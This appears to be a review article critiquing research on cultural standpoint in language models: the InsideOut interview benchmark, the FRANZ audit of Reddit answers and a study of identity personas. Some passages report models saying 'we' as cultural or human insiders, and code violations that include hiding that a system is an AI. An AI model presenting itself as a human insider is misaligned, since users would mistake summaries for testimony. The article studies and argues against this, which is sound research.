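$$\text{CPD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{c}\left(\text{CEP}_c - \overline{\text{CEP}}\right)^2}$$

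It is zero if a model sounds foreign equally often in every country, whether that is never or always.

The Cultural Alignment Gap (CAG) compares the United States with the average of the other nine countries. Despite its name, it does not measure cultural alignment in the sense of matching survey answers.

$$\text{CAG} = \text{CEP}_{\text{US}} - \overline{\text{CEP}}_{\text{others}}$$

For GPT-4o, the nine other countries average 58.22, so the formula gives 6.50 − 58.22 = −51.72. Wan and colleagues report 51.72, without the minus sign. They also report a CPD of 18.93 for GPT-4o, but their formula gives 17.96. Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, as many statistics programs do by default, gives 18.93. Neither discrepancy affects the conclusions. The CPD also adds less information than it seems to, because much of it comes from the United States. Without that country, GPT-4o's CPD would be about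 10.

### Results for five models

The table gives the percentage of outsider scripts for each country and model, with the two summary metrics at the bottom.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 6.5 | 15.7 | 4.7 | 9.2 | 21.0 |
| India | 50.9 | 39.5 | 20.6 | 18.9 | 47.7 |
| China | 42.2 | 48.9 | 46.4 | 44.8 | 51.6 |
| Pakistan | 46.9 | 42.1 | 49.0 | 45.8 | 58.6 |
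| Russia | 61.5 | 41.9 | 60.5 | 45.8 | 57.6 |
| United Arab Emirates | 62.5 | 49.0 | 65.4 | 52.1 | 67.3 |
| Mexico | 57.3 | 62.9 | 63.6 | 60.3 | 59.3 |
| Cuba | 70.2 | 51.5 | 70.1 | 57.7 | 56.5 |
| Zambia | 59.8 | 62.3 | 53.3 | 67.6 | 64.1 |
| Papua New Guinea | 72.5 | 94.0 | 85.0 | 86.6 | 79.2 |
| **CPD** | 18.9 | 20.2 | 23.7 | 22.4 | 15.1 |
| **CAG** | 51.7 | 38.9 | 52.4 | 44.0 | 39.2 |

All five models wrote the smallest share of outsider scripts for the United States and the largest for Papua New Guinea. Wan and colleagues' claim that models "disproportionately default" to outsider stances for non-Western cultures is true in comparison with the United States. But averaged over the five models, outsider scripts were still a minority for China (47%), Pakistan (48%) and India (36%). Mistral and Qwen took an outsider stance in only about a fifth of their scripts for India, roughly the same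 share as DeepSeek's for the United States.

Qwen and DeepSeek come from Chinese companies, but neither wrote about China as an insider would. Qwen's interviewer sounded foreign in 45% of Chinese scripts and 9% of American ones. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found a similar pattern with survey questions, as models leaned towards the same few countries wherever their makers were based. The language of the prompts may matter here, since a Chinese reporter would not normally interview a Chinese student in English.

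### How far to trust the percentages

The percentages depend on the judge, which Wan and colleagues checked against two volunteers, college students with good English and some familiarity with cultural studies. Both labelled the same 100 GPT-4o scripts, ten from each country. The kappa between the two students was 0.60, which means they agreed on about 80 scripts if half the labels were "outsider", as roughly half of the judge's were for GPT-4o. Wan and colleagues call the students expert annotators and take their disagreement as a sign that the task is inherently subjective. That may be so, but the students also had no detailed definition to work from. The researchers also didn't recruit them as members of the cultures in the scripts, and such members might have noticed things that the students missed.

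When the researchers added o4-mini as a third rater, Fleiss' kappa, a version of the measure for more than two raters, was 0.53. This figure includes the students' agreement with each other, so the judge's agreement with them was probably a little lower. Choosing the best of seven judges on 100 scripts also tends to overstate the winner's agreement. The six other candidates did worse. GPT-5-mini, a newer OpenAI model, reached 0.38, and Llama 3.1 scored −0.16, below chance. Models answer this one question very differently, so another judge could have produced a quite different table.

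Purely random mistakes by the judge couldn't have created the gap between the United States and the other countries, because they would pull every country's percentage towards the same value and make the gap smaller. Mistakes that depend on the country might have. A judge trained on much the same text as the models might take "What does this festival mean to your family?" as small talk when the festival is Thanksgiving and as a tourist's question when it is a sing-sing in the Papua New Guinea highlands. Ten hand-labelled scripts per country are too few to show whether this happens, though with many more a researcher could estimate such errors and correct for them.

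The templates raise a separate problem. ChatGPT drafted ten, and Wan and colleagues kept four that they considered culturally neutral. But one of the four casts the model as a "news correspondent" and another asks for an "on-site cultural report", which both suggest a reporter sent from elsewhere. An English-speaking correspondent is usually a foreigner in Mexico but not in Ohio, so some of the gap may reflect, fairly accurately, how English-language journalism works. Each template produced 1,000 scripts, so a breakdown by template would show whether "correspondent" made a difference.

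The choice of countries limits what can be concluded from the gap. Wan and colleagues say they drew two countries at random from each of five continents, but the list contains four countries from Asia, three from the Americas and one each from Africa, Europe and Oceania. More seriously, the United States is the only English-speaking Western country on the list. The paper concludes that models have an American standpoint. The results would be the same if models described Ireland, Australia or Germany equally from the inside, and so had a Western standpoint, or the standpoint of places with a lot of English text online. Including those three countries would have helped to separate these explanations.

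InsideOut also has no scripts by human reporters to compare with the models' scripts. *NewsInterview* (2024) shows that such a comparison is feasible. It found that human journalists acknowledged what their source had said in about 9% of their utterances, while language models almost never did. For InsideOut, the natural baseline would be Zambian journalists interviewing Zambians. Journalists often ask things on behalf of their audience ("For listeners who have never been to a Kuomboka, what happens?"), and the judge might well call that outsider language. If it did so in half of the Zambian journalists' scripts, GPT-4o's 60% would be close to the human baseline and hardly worth reporting.

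The models date from 2024, and all except GPT-4o are small, with seven or eight billion parameters. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the benchmark on newer models, so the percentages are weak evidence about the chatbots people use now. The direction of the gap in the 2024 models is fairly convincing, since the gap is large and all five show it, but its exact size and cause are much less certain.

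### Lanterns, headdresses and individualism

The yes/no question mainly captures voice. To examine the choice of content, Wan and colleagues looked for the words that set each country's scripts apart. For every word *w*, they counted how often it occurs in one country's scripts (*a*) and in the scripts for all the others (*b*), added a small constant to each count to avoid dividing by zero, and calculated

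$$z_w = \frac{\log(a/b)}{\sqrt{1/a + 1/b}}$$

The numerator is large when a word is concentrated in one country. The denominator lowers the scores of rare words, whose ratios could be due to chance. A word that occurs 90 times in the Zambian scripts and 10 times elsewhere scores about 6.6, whereas a word that occurs 9 times there and once elsewhere scores about 2.1, although the ratio is 9 to 1 in both cases.

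Some of the highest-scoring words were:

| Country | Distinctive words |
|---|---|
| China | confucianism, opera, filial, piety, dragon, lantern, dynasty |
| Pakistan | kebabs, truck, prophet, devotion, sacrifice |
| Papua New Guinea | feathers, headdresses, shells, tribes, mud, ceremonial |
| Russia | ballet, soviet, winter, swan, pancakes, orthodox |
| Zambia | king, maize, beadwork, initiation, womanhood, healers |
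| United States | inclusion, individualism, immigrants, jazz, melting, systemic |

Wan and colleagues read the lists as a stereotypical focus on tradition outside the United States. In the models' scripts, American interviewees talk about ideas and social problems, while Papua New Guinean interviewees talk about feathers. The paper's example questions also differ this way. Americans get questions about personal growth, while Chinese and Pakistani interviewees have to explain how their traditions are coping with modern life. The questions about tradition impose an explanatory frame because they assume that tradition and modernity are opposed.

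But the method exaggerates the contrast. It selects words that appear in one country's scripts but not in the others, so it leaves out anything common to all ten. If every interviewee complained about rent, "rent" would not appear in any of the lists. Interviews by local journalists would also produce distinctive words, and Russian ones might well include "orthodox" and "winter". The benchmark's prompts also ask for interviews about culture. Three of the five interviewee occupations are in the arts, which may be why there is so much ballet, opera and jazz.

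A second analysis, topic modelling, is less open to the first objection. Wan and colleagues ran it with a single topic per country, which is roughly the same as listing the most frequent words. "Traditional" was among the top five words for all six non-American countries whose lists they print. The American list had "think" instead. Both groups of scripts were supposed to be about culture, so the prompts alone don't explain the difference.

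Members of a culture sometimes object to this kind of content. In *TALES* (2025), Indian participants complained that stories written by language models relied on cultural markers that outsiders would notice. In one story set in Rajasthan, pupils went to school in an *angrakhi* and a *lehenga*. The garments were real and from the right part of India, but a participant thought they were better suited to a festival. Although the participants were judging stories and not interviews, a list like "feathers, headdresses, shells" is open to the same complaint. Finding out whether Papua New Guineans would make it would require asking them.

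### More knowledge did not help

One possible cause is that the models know less about Zambia than about the United States. If so, giving them more information should make their interviewers sound less foreign. Wan and colleagues collected text about the countries, from Wikipedia in one version and Reddit in another, and added the five most relevant documents to each of GPT-4o's prompts. The extra text did not reduce the bias in this preliminary test.

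This result is consistent with the distinction between facts and standpoint, but it is weak evidence for it, because the test covered one model and much of the added text may itself have been written from an outsider's standpoint. An encyclopedia article, for example, explains an initiation ceremony to people who have never seen one. It gives a model more material for questions about the ceremony, but no information about what two Zambians would discuss over lunch.

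A newer study provides stronger support, though for a different kind of text. In *Knowing Is Not Telling*, Sun, Chen and Jiang (2026) tested how GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 describe nine peoples who live on both sides of China's southwestern border, such as the Hmong (Miao in Chinese) and the Wa. For each fact, they asked a yes/no question, such as whether communities in different countries share an origin or a ritual, and separately asked for an open description without mentioning the link. The models often answered the factual question correctly but described the people as belonging to a single country. This framing appeared in 10.1% of GPT-5.1's English answers and 62.6% of DeepSeek's Chinese ones. Three other models showed the same gap between their factual answers and their descriptions.

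Sun and colleagues also used an LLM judge, but they gave it a rubric with four dimensions and recruited a qualified annotator for each of the nine communities to check it. The judge and these annotators agreed at 0.75 on a scale for numerical scores, which isn't directly comparable with the 0.53 for InsideOut. They measured the explanatory frame, in this case the assumption that a people belongs to one state. A model can have a fact available and still leave it out of the story, so adding facts won't reliably fix the problem.

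### Closing the gap by making everyone foreign

Wan and colleagues' second hypothesis was that models haven't learned what a fair interview requires. To test it, they asked GPT-4o how to write interviews about cultures objectively, with neither too little nor too much familiarity. It produced ten guidelines, such as avoiding stereotypes and asking whether a custom is regional. The simplest mitigation method, Fairness Intervention Pillars, adds these guidelines to the prompt.

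The other methods, called Mitigation via Fairness Agents, have the model revise its work. In the single-agent version, the model writes a script, criticises it against the guidelines and rewrites it. The hierarchical version divides the work among a planner, a critic and a refiner, each a language model with its own instructions. In the version that Wan and colleagues added for the 2026 paper, an agent keeps reviewing the script and requesting rewrites until it judges the script good enough.

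To reduce computing costs, the researchers tested these methods on 50 prompts per country. The gap shrank for every model, and for Llama it fell by 89.7%, from 42.83 to 4.41. The next table shows how the underlying percentages changed with one agent method for each model.

| Model | Outsider scripts, US | Outsider scripts, other nine | CAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% → 80% | 61% → 93% | 60.56 (printed as 56.31) → 12.51 |
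| Llama 3.1 | 13% → 77% | 56% → 82% | 42.83 → 4.41 |
| Mistral | 5% → 52% | 58% → 67% | 53.44 → 15.15 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 4% → 82% | 59% → 91% | 55.00 → 9.60 |
| DeepSeek | 30% → 64% | 58% → 79% | 28.07 → 14.51 |

The gap of 56.31 printed in the "original" row for GPT-4o is wrong. The row's ten percentages give a gap of 60.56, although they do give the printed CPD. The correct gap would make the method look slightly better.

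In every row, the average for the nine other countries went up. The interviewers became more foreign in countries like Zambia and Pakistan, not more at home, and they became far more foreign in the United States, which left little room for a gap. This counts fully as an improvement on CPD and CAG. A one-line instruction to write as a visiting foreigner would presumably bring both close to zero.

The guidelines make this outcome likely. Nine of them come with an example of a good question, and four of those examples contain "your community" or "your culture". An interviewer who uses such phrases sounds like a non-member, which is what the judge has to look for. The mitigation results therefore show that models can follow instructions that make them sound like non-members, not that they had lacked an understanding of fairness, as the second hypothesis holds.

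In one of the paper's worked examples, GPT-4o interviews Henry, a 50-year-old American writer, and brings up Thanksgiving without explaining it. The reviewing agent objects that the script assumes shared knowledge and has "insufficient outsider positioning". After two rewrites, the interviewer asks Henry what a reader who has never heard of Thanksgiving should understand first. The final version also improves on the original by covering differences between communities and criticism of the holiday. In another example, about Obon (a Japanese festival, although Japan is not one of the ten countries), a critic adds questions about regional differences and about how the festival has changed. A local reporter could ask those questions as easily as a foreign one, so a script can become less stereotyped without moving closer to an outsider's standpoint.

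The small number of scripts also makes the ranking of the methods uncertain. If 80% of 50 American scripts are outsider scripts, the standard error of that percentage alone is nearly six points. Qwen's gap was 9.88 with the guidelines in the prompt and 9.60 with the hierarchical agents, a difference too small at this sample size to show which method works better.

### Equal distance or an insider voice

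Whether these methods succeed depends on what a model should aim for. Wan and colleagues think it should aim for consistency, so a reporter may be an insider or an outsider as long as the stance is the same for every culture. A model that takes one culture's viewpoint by default will over-represent that culture's values and prejudices, and may favour it when handing out resources, although the benchmark doesn't test how models hand out resources.

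Explaining Diwali carefully while leaving Thanksgiving unexplained suggests to an Indian reader that Thanksgiving is the normal one. Miner's article on the Nacirema made the same point by treating Americans as a people in need of explanation. A model also has no home town, so keeping its distance can be more honest than writing "we Zambians". And a benchmark that rewarded insider voice might encourage little more than the use of pronouns such as "we".

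Equal treatment doesn't help a Zambian reader who is tired of reading about Zambia as a foreign country. After the mitigation, she would more often encounter an interviewer who sounds like an outsider. Americans would now encounter one too, but they have plenty of other journalism that treats their lives as ordinary.

"Outsider" can also mean different positions. The interviewer who has Henry explain Thanksgiving is writing for somebody outside the United States, while the one who asks a Papua New Guinean about headdresses may well be writing for an American. Both scripts count as outsider, so the gap between them is zero, even though an American perspective could be shaping the second interview. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) argues more generally that language models always write from some standpoint, and that their apparent neutrality comes from a particular body of text, set of raters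 and company's rules. An objective interviewer built from GPT-4o's own idea of objectivity is a fair example of this.

Which goal is right depends on the interview's audience. A news agency with readers in a hundred countries has reason to explain Thanksgiving and Diwali with equal care, so a small gap between countries is a sensible target for its scripts. A radio station in Lusaka needs an interviewer who doesn't ask Zambian guests to explain everyday Zambian food. InsideOut's prompts don't specify the employer or the audience, so the judge cannot tell which of these jobs the model was doing. If a prompt named the Lusaka station, an outsider script would be a mistake, and the share of outsider scripts in each country would matter more than the gap between countries.

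## Answers to Reddit questions from seven countries: the FRANZ audit

InsideOut's interview prompts don't specify who will read the script. A question on Reddit, a discussion site divided into forums called subreddits, gives more information about the reader, because a real person asks it in a particular forum. Someone posting on r/AskPhilippines about a quarrel with an aunt probably doesn't need an introduction to Filipino families. Pawar and colleagues collected about 376,000 such questions, had three language models answer them, and labelled every answer using a framework called FRANZ. Most answers read as if an outsider had written them. Answers with an insider's voice were more likely to sound empathetic, validating or emotional, so the judge may have been partly detecting a chatty first-person style rather than a cultural standpoint.

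### From subreddits to labels

The questions make up a dataset called SQUARE. To build it, the researchers started with forums with names like r/AskARussian, added others with a country or nationality in the name, and cut the resulting 408 candidates to 57, although their appendix lists 64. They assigned each forum to India, China, the Philippines, the United States, Korea, Russia or Turkey. About 195,000 questions, more than half of the total, come from the forums assigned to India, and about 9,000 come from those assigned to Turkey.

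Three open models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (12 billion) and Ministral 3 (14 billion), each answered every question once. They are far smaller than the systems behind the leading commercial chatbots. The prompt contained the post, the name of the subreddit and an instruction to answer directly as a helpful assistant. It assigned no persona, so any answer that used a phrase like "we Indians" did so without an instruction to write as an insider.

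LLM judges then labelled four features of each answer. One is insider or outsider positioning, which corresponds roughly to voice. Another is generalizing language, which attributes a lasting trait or habit to a whole group, as in "Koreans are impatient" but not "some Koreans are impatient".

FRANZ uses nine of the human-like cues listed in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025). They include personal history, emotions, empathy and validation (telling users that their feelings or choices make sense).

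The last feature is whether an answer follows the conversational maxims that the philosopher Paul Grice set out in 1975. He thought people in conversation expect one another to be truthful (quality), to give as much information as the listener needs and no more (quantity), to stay relevant (relation), and to be clear and brief (manner). FRANZ changes the quality maxim because a model's beliefs can't be checked. Its judge checks whether the answer explains its statements instead. This standard is awkward for insider talk, because a Korean who tells another Korean to make seaweed soup for a birthday has no reason to explain why.

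### What counts as an insider

FRANZ's judge prompt defines both standpoints, which InsideOut's does not. An insider writes as a member of the group and may express personal feelings, shared experiences or knowledge that others lack. An outsider describes the group from an external, observational or objective position. The judge must give a reason before choosing a label, and the prompt instructs it not to "simply list the pronouns used". That instruction is an improvement, because a writer's standpoint also shows in what they leave unexplained.

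The prompt's two worked examples conflict with its instruction. In one, a teacher writes about what "we" wish parents knew, and the sample answer classifies the text as an insider's because it uses "we" and "us". In the other, the writer is classified as an outsider for calling nurses "they". The judge is Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and a model of that size may well copy the reasoning in the examples instead of following the instruction.

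The printed prompt also gives the judge the answer without the question or the forum's name, so the judge has to decide whether the writer belongs to a group without knowing which group matters. If an answer on r/AskTurkey began "As developers, we usually avoid this", the judge could reasonably label it insider, although the sentence has nothing to do with being Turkish.

Answers that give no hint of whether the writer belongs to the culture are also hard to classify. FRANZ's definition of an outsider includes anyone with an objective standpoint, so a plain answer about the annual fee on an Indian credit card will probably count as outsider, even though an Indian bank clerk might have written it. InsideOut counted a script as insider unless something in it sounded foreign. Because the two benchmarks treat neutral text in nearly opposite ways, their percentages are not comparable.

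### Mostly outsiders

All three models took an outsider position in most of their answers. Ministral wrote as an insider most often, at a rate about 11 percentage points above the other two. This comparison is fairer than one between countries because the models answered the same posts. The researchers also compared the models on the three most common topics in each country. Ministral had the highest insider rate in 19 of these 21 country-topic combinations and tied with Llama in the other two.

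The high share of outsider answers is harder to interpret. Many of the questions are about careers, health or technology, and a careful answer to them often takes no cultural standpoint. SQUARE also lacks a human baseline. The researchers could have built one, because they kept only posts that had comments. Running the same judge on those comments would show how often Reddit users themselves write as insiders when answering the same questions.

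Generalizing language appeared in at most 15% of any model's answers. It was largely independent of positioning, although Pawar and colleagues had suspected that a model without an insider's perspective might fall back on broad claims about the group. Ministral wrote as an insider most often and also generalized the most, but its insider answers were not especially likely to generalize. This is plausible, since people often stereotype their own group, as in "We Russians never smile at strangers." Making a model sound more like an insider therefore won't necessarily stop it from stereotyping.

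However, noise in the labels may hide a weak connection. When two people checked the judge's work, each rejected 29% of its "generalizing" labels. Random errors at that rate would make two features look less related than they are.

Following Grice's maxims was also mostly unrelated to positioning. The models tended to explain themselves well but write too much. Gemma followed the maxims best overall. Pawar and colleagues add that the maxims reflect Western norms of conversation, so some apparent violations may be polite in other cultures.

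### Insider voice and warmth

To find out whether two features go together, the researchers compared how often one appears with and without the other:

$$\Delta = P(E=1 \mid C=1) - P(E=1 \mid C=0)$$

*C* and *E* each represent a feature, such as insider positioning or empathy, and equal 1 when an answer has that feature. Suppose a model writes 200 insider answers and 800 outsider answers. If 60 of the insider answers and 80 of the outsider answers are empathetic, the empathy rates are 30% and 10%, so Δ is 0.20.

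The calculation also works in reverse. Of the 140 empathetic answers in this example, 60 (about 43%) are insider. Of the 860 others, 140 (about 16%) are insider, so Δ in this direction is about 0.27.

Pawar and colleagues estimated these probabilities with a regression method that accounts for correlation between the three models' answers to the same post. They found that answers with insider positioning were generally more likely to contain empathy, validation and emotional wording, and that answers with any of these features were more likely to use insider positioning. The strength of the link varied by country, and the models did not rank in a consistent order.

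The two directions overlap. With simple proportions like those in the example, if insider answers are more often empathetic, then empathetic answers must more often take the insider position. The researchers also report a larger effect when they started from the human-like cue, but the arithmetic produces this whenever the cue is rarer than insider positioning, as it is in the example. Neither result shows that one feature causes the other, even though the paper's charts call them "cause" and "effect". For example, a distressed post about a family may lead a model to produce both.

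The judges could also have produced some of the link. Pawar and colleagues argue that it is not an artefact of prompting, because independent judges assigned the labels, though they also warn that too many human-like cues can make an answer seem culturally nuanced. But both judges were the same Llama model with different instructions, reading the same answer, so both may have reacted to the same first-person phrases. If a reply said "I know how hard it is when your parents won't listen," for example, one judge could label it empathetic because it expresses sympathy, and the other could label it insider because the writer seems to have had such parents.

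Emotional wording partly overlaps with insider positioning by definition, because the positioning prompt lists "personal feelings" among the signs of an insider. Validation does not have this overlap. For example, one model replied, "It's great that you're looking for alternative forums", which praises the user without claiming to belong to any group. A link between validation and insider positioning is therefore more informative than one between emotion and insider positioning.

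Counting first-person words separately would help to show whether shared pronouns explain the link in FRANZ. Ibrahim and colleagues did this in their study with a simple text search, because first-person pronouns far outnumbered other signs of personhood and could obscure them. If the link persisted among answers with no "I" or "we", shared pronouns could not explain it.

### When a model writes "we"

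"We" doesn't always imply membership in a culture. In "let's see how we can shorten this letter", it means the user and the program working together. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (2025) gives an example of a system that implied it was human by writing that language "is what makes us different than other animals". "We usually give cash at weddings" implies something more specific, that the writer has been a guest at weddings in a particular place.

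*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) suggests why models write this way. A model first learns to predict text by imitating many kinds of writer, most of them human, and later training refines one character, the assistant, out of that material. The assistant keeps some human habits. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology". On this account, a cultural "we" is unsurprising, since much of the training text about life in Manila comes from people who live there and write "we" about it.

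The wording of the question seems to matter too. *Why Do LLMs Think They Are Human?*, an essay on a personal website, examines 2,200 answers from 11 models on topics such as dreaming and jealousy. The models included themselves among humans in 85% of answers when the question used "we", and in 50% when it named no group. This is one person's count, and it concerns humanity rather than nationality. But the same effect may well lead a model to answer with "we" when a Reddit user asks why "we Indians" do something.

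There is a case for letting a model speak as an insider. A Filipina who asks how to refuse a loan to a cousin may find an answer about "Filipino family culture" cold and slightly insulting, as if she had asked about somebody else's family. "We all have that cousin" treats her situation as ordinary. People's expectations of AI also differ between countries. Pawar and colleagues cite Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, who found that human-like design affected engagement and trust differently in different parts of the world.

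The case against a chatbot saying "we" about a culture is that the sentence is false. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design code for chatbots that rules out "we" and "ours" when they imply that the system shares a human identity, along with invented relationships, homes, routines and lived experiences. Huang and colleagues wrote the code with input from psychologists and trust-and-safety practitioners, mainly out of concern about emotional dependence. An informed adult can override it, for instance by asking for role-play. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their requirements may not transfer to other cultures.

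A model's use of a cultural "we" also causes harm that has little to do with dependence. "We usually give cash" sounds like testimony from a local guest, which a reader unsure what to bring to a wedding will reasonably trust more than a summary of web pages. But the model is only offering such a summary. It also presents the custom as shared by people who may disagree with one another about giving cash.

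The case against seems stronger, mainly because a model can be warm without falsely claiming to be an insider. FRANZ's results also suggest this, since Gemma was the most validating model in 17 of the 21 combinations of country and topic but wasn't the most likely to write as an insider in any of them. Without pretending to share the Filipina's background, a model can tell her that refusing is reasonable, skip the lecture on family values, and suggest an excuse that her aunts would accept.

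Newer commercial models may write phrases like "we Filipinos" less often than the small models in FRANZ. Huang and colleagues tested 26 models on messages chosen because earlier models had broken the code when replying to them. Grok-4.7 broke it in 13.8% of checks, GPT-6-Astra in 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 28.6%, while open models from DeepSeek and Qwen broke it in around 60%. These rates cover many kinds of violation, from flattery to hiding that the system is an AI, so they don't measure how often a current model would use such phrases.

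### How far to trust the labels

Two annotators checked 150 answers for each feature. The table shows how often each annotator accepted the judge's label. For the cues and the maxim, the figures combine labels of "present" and "absent".

| Judge's label | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Insider | 75% | 100% |
| Outsider | 99% | 96% |
| Generalizing | 71% | 71% |
| Not generalizing | 100% | 98% |
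| Empathy | 94% | 95% |
| Validation | 83% | 87% |
| Emotions | 98% | 98% |
| Maxim of relation | 51% | 73% |

The outsider labels look reliable, but the insider labels are the ones that matter for the link with warmth, and the two annotators disagreed about those. One accepted them all and the other rejected a quarter. Pawar and colleagues report an agreement score of 0.86 on these labels, but the score adds no information, because their formula always gives 0.86 when one annotator accepts everything and the other accepts three quarters.

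The procedure probably also made the judge look more accurate than it was. Each annotator saw the judge's label next to the answer and chose "correct" or "incorrect" from a menu. People tend to accept a plausible label, especially in borderline cases, and the annotators would have disagreed more often if they had labelled the answers from scratch. The researchers' measure of agreement also makes no correction for chance. They avoided kappa, which does, because it can be misleadingly low when one label is very common.

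The annotators' instructions also differed from the judge's. Annotators were told that an insider's answer takes a nuanced perspective and does not try to "reinforce a Western narrative". The judge's prompt doesn't mention this matter of explanatory frame, so an annotator could accept a label for a reason that wasn't in that prompt. The paper describes the two annotators as experienced in evaluating automated responses but does not say whether they came from any of the seven countries.

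The researchers tested the judge only on Llama's answers, although Ministral's higher insider rate is one of the main findings. If Ministral merely says "I" and "we" more often, a judge that relies on pronouns would exaggerate the difference.

Another reason to doubt the judge is that when Wan and colleagues tried a Llama 3.1 model as a judge for InsideOut, its agreement with human raters was below chance. FRANZ's added definitions may well have helped, but a check in which annotators could not see the labels would be much better evidence of that.

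### Forums that stand for countries

Pawar and colleagues rule out direct comparisons between countries because users in each country's forums asked different questions. FRANZ therefore can't confirm InsideOut's main finding, that models sound more foreign when they write about places other than the United States. The researchers use it to compare models within each country.

The list of forums shows why this restriction is needed. Korea's four forums are about film, food, beauty products and living in Korea, all subjects that attract foreigners. Speech and language is the largest topic in the Chinese data, with 37% of the posts, and one of the forums is r/ChineseLanguage, where people discuss learning Chinese. A learner may want an answer that explains Chinese tones from the outside. The Chinese list also includes r/ChineseLaserCutters, which is about machines, and the American list includes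 r/CopaAmerica, named after South America's football championship.

*Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (2024), an earlier study of Reddit, used four general forums to represent India, including r/india and r/IndiaSpeaks. Only one of the four, r/AskIndia, is on SQUARE's Indian list, which otherwise consists mostly of forums on particular interests, such as cricket and skincare.

SQUARE mistakenly assigns r/IndianCountry, a forum for Native Americans, to India. "Indian Country" is a common American term for Native peoples and their lands, and *Engaging with Indian Country*, a resource page at Emory University, uses it in this sense. The error probably has little effect on the totals because there are many other Indian posts, but it exposes a gap in the method. If a Cherokee user asked about funeral customs and a model replied "in our Hindu families, the eldest son lights the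 pyre", the judge would see only the reply and could correctly label it insider, even though it speaks from a different culture than the user's.

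## Persona answers compared with texts by members and non-members

InsideOut and FRANZ both depend on a judge's idea of what an outsider sounds like, because neither includes texts written by insiders and outsiders. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) collected such texts for *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. They had members of a group answer questions as themselves and non-members answer the same questions as if they were members, then measured which set a model's persona answers resembled more. For some groups and some kinds of question, the models' answers were closer to those of non-members. The study covers groups within the United States, defined by traits such as race, age and disability, and its models date from 2023, but researchers could apply the same design to any culture.

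### Three sets of answers

A text by a group member answering as themselves is an in-group portrayal, and a text by a non-member answering as if they were a member is an out-group imitation. Wang and colleagues collected 100 of each for 16 identities from 3,200 participants. The identities cover race, gender, combinations of the two, age and disability. Of the 100 people who imitated a woman, 99 were men, and 83 of the 100 who imitated a Black man identified as White.

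GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored each generated another 100 answers per identity and question. The prompt was to speak from the perspective of, for example, a Black woman living in America.

One question was about lived experience: what is it like to be a member of this group in American society today? Two more were about political opinions, on topics where surveys showed large differences between the groups. There were also annotation tasks, such as judging whether a social media post was offensive. Everyone answered in their own words.

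Before comparing the texts, the researchers deleted phrases such as "as a woman" so that these labels would not determine the result. The remaining differences could come from voice, choice of content or explanatory frame, and the method does not separate them.

### Measuring which set is closer

The main comparison uses text embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between texts with embeddings *a* and *b* is

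$$d(a,b) = 1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

This example uses embeddings of two numbers, though real ones contain hundreds. Suppose the embedding of a model's answer is (1, 0), that of a member's text is (0.6, 0.8) and that of a non-member's text is (0.8, 0.6). Each vector has length 1, so the answer's cosine distance is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 from the member's text and 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 from the non-member's.

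For each model answer, Wang and colleagues found the nearest member text and the nearest non-member text. If an answer's distances to three member texts are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, and its distances to three non-member texts are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8, the answer counts as closer to the non-members, because 0.2 is less than 0.4. The average distance is 0.53 for both groups, so a measure based on averages would give a tie.

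With 100 model answers, there are 100 nearest distances to each set. A t-test checks whether the gap between their averages is larger than chance would usually produce:

$$t = \frac{\bar{d}_{\text{in}} - \bar{d}_{\text{out}}}{\sqrt{s_{\text{in}}^2/n + s_{\text{out}}^2/n}}$$

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the distances and *n* is the number of answers. Suppose that for 100 answers the average distance is 0.40 to the nearest member and 0.36 to the nearest non-member, and both standard deviations are 0.10. Then *t* is 0.04 / 0.014, or about 2.8, which is above the threshold of roughly 2 for statistical significance. A gap of 0.02 would give a *t* of about 1.4, which is not significant. With 400 answers, the same gap would give about 2.8, so even a small gap can be significant when there are enough answers.

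Wang and colleagues used five other measures as a check:

- the average embedding distance over all pairs of texts
- the average difference in words and two-word phrases over all pairs
- the difference in words and phrases from the nearest text
- the gap between average ratings on a five-point scale, such as how hard each answer makes life in America seem
- the Wasserstein distance between the ratings, which is roughly how far one set of ratings would have to shift to match the other

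The participants rated their own answers, while GPT-3.5 rated the models'.

### Results by identity and question

Six measures and four models give 24 comparisons for the question about lived experience and 48 for the two political questions combined. For each identity that Wang and colleagues single out, the table shows in how many comparisons the models were significantly closer to out-group imitation.

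| Persona | Lived experience, of 24 | Political opinion, of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |
| Member of Generation Z | not singled out | 27 |
| Woman | not singled out | 26 |

If the models were equally close to both sets, only about one comparison in 40 would come out this way by chance. But the six measures all use the same texts, so 23 out of 24 is weaker evidence than 23 separate experiments would be. The list leaves out Black and Asian people, so minority status alone does not predict the result. The annotation tasks showed no such effect, probably because personas and identities made little difference to anyone's answers there.

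When GPT-4 wrote about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". A sighted person imagining blindness might well mention this, whereas a blind voter might give a view on asylum law. Models answering as non-binary people often wrote about others ignoring their pronouns. Non-binary participants' own answers were more varied, and one participant used both "he" and "they".

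The models' answers also varied less than people's on nearly every measure. Across 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five points on the rating scale. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, did not fix this. GPT-4 became incoherent before its answers were as varied in meaning as the human ones.

The comparison with non-members warrants caution. Wang and colleagues compared members' texts directly with those of non-members imitating them and found no significant difference in many cases, although the difference was clearer for Black people and Black women. If members and imitators write nearly the same things, it matters little which of them a model is closer to.

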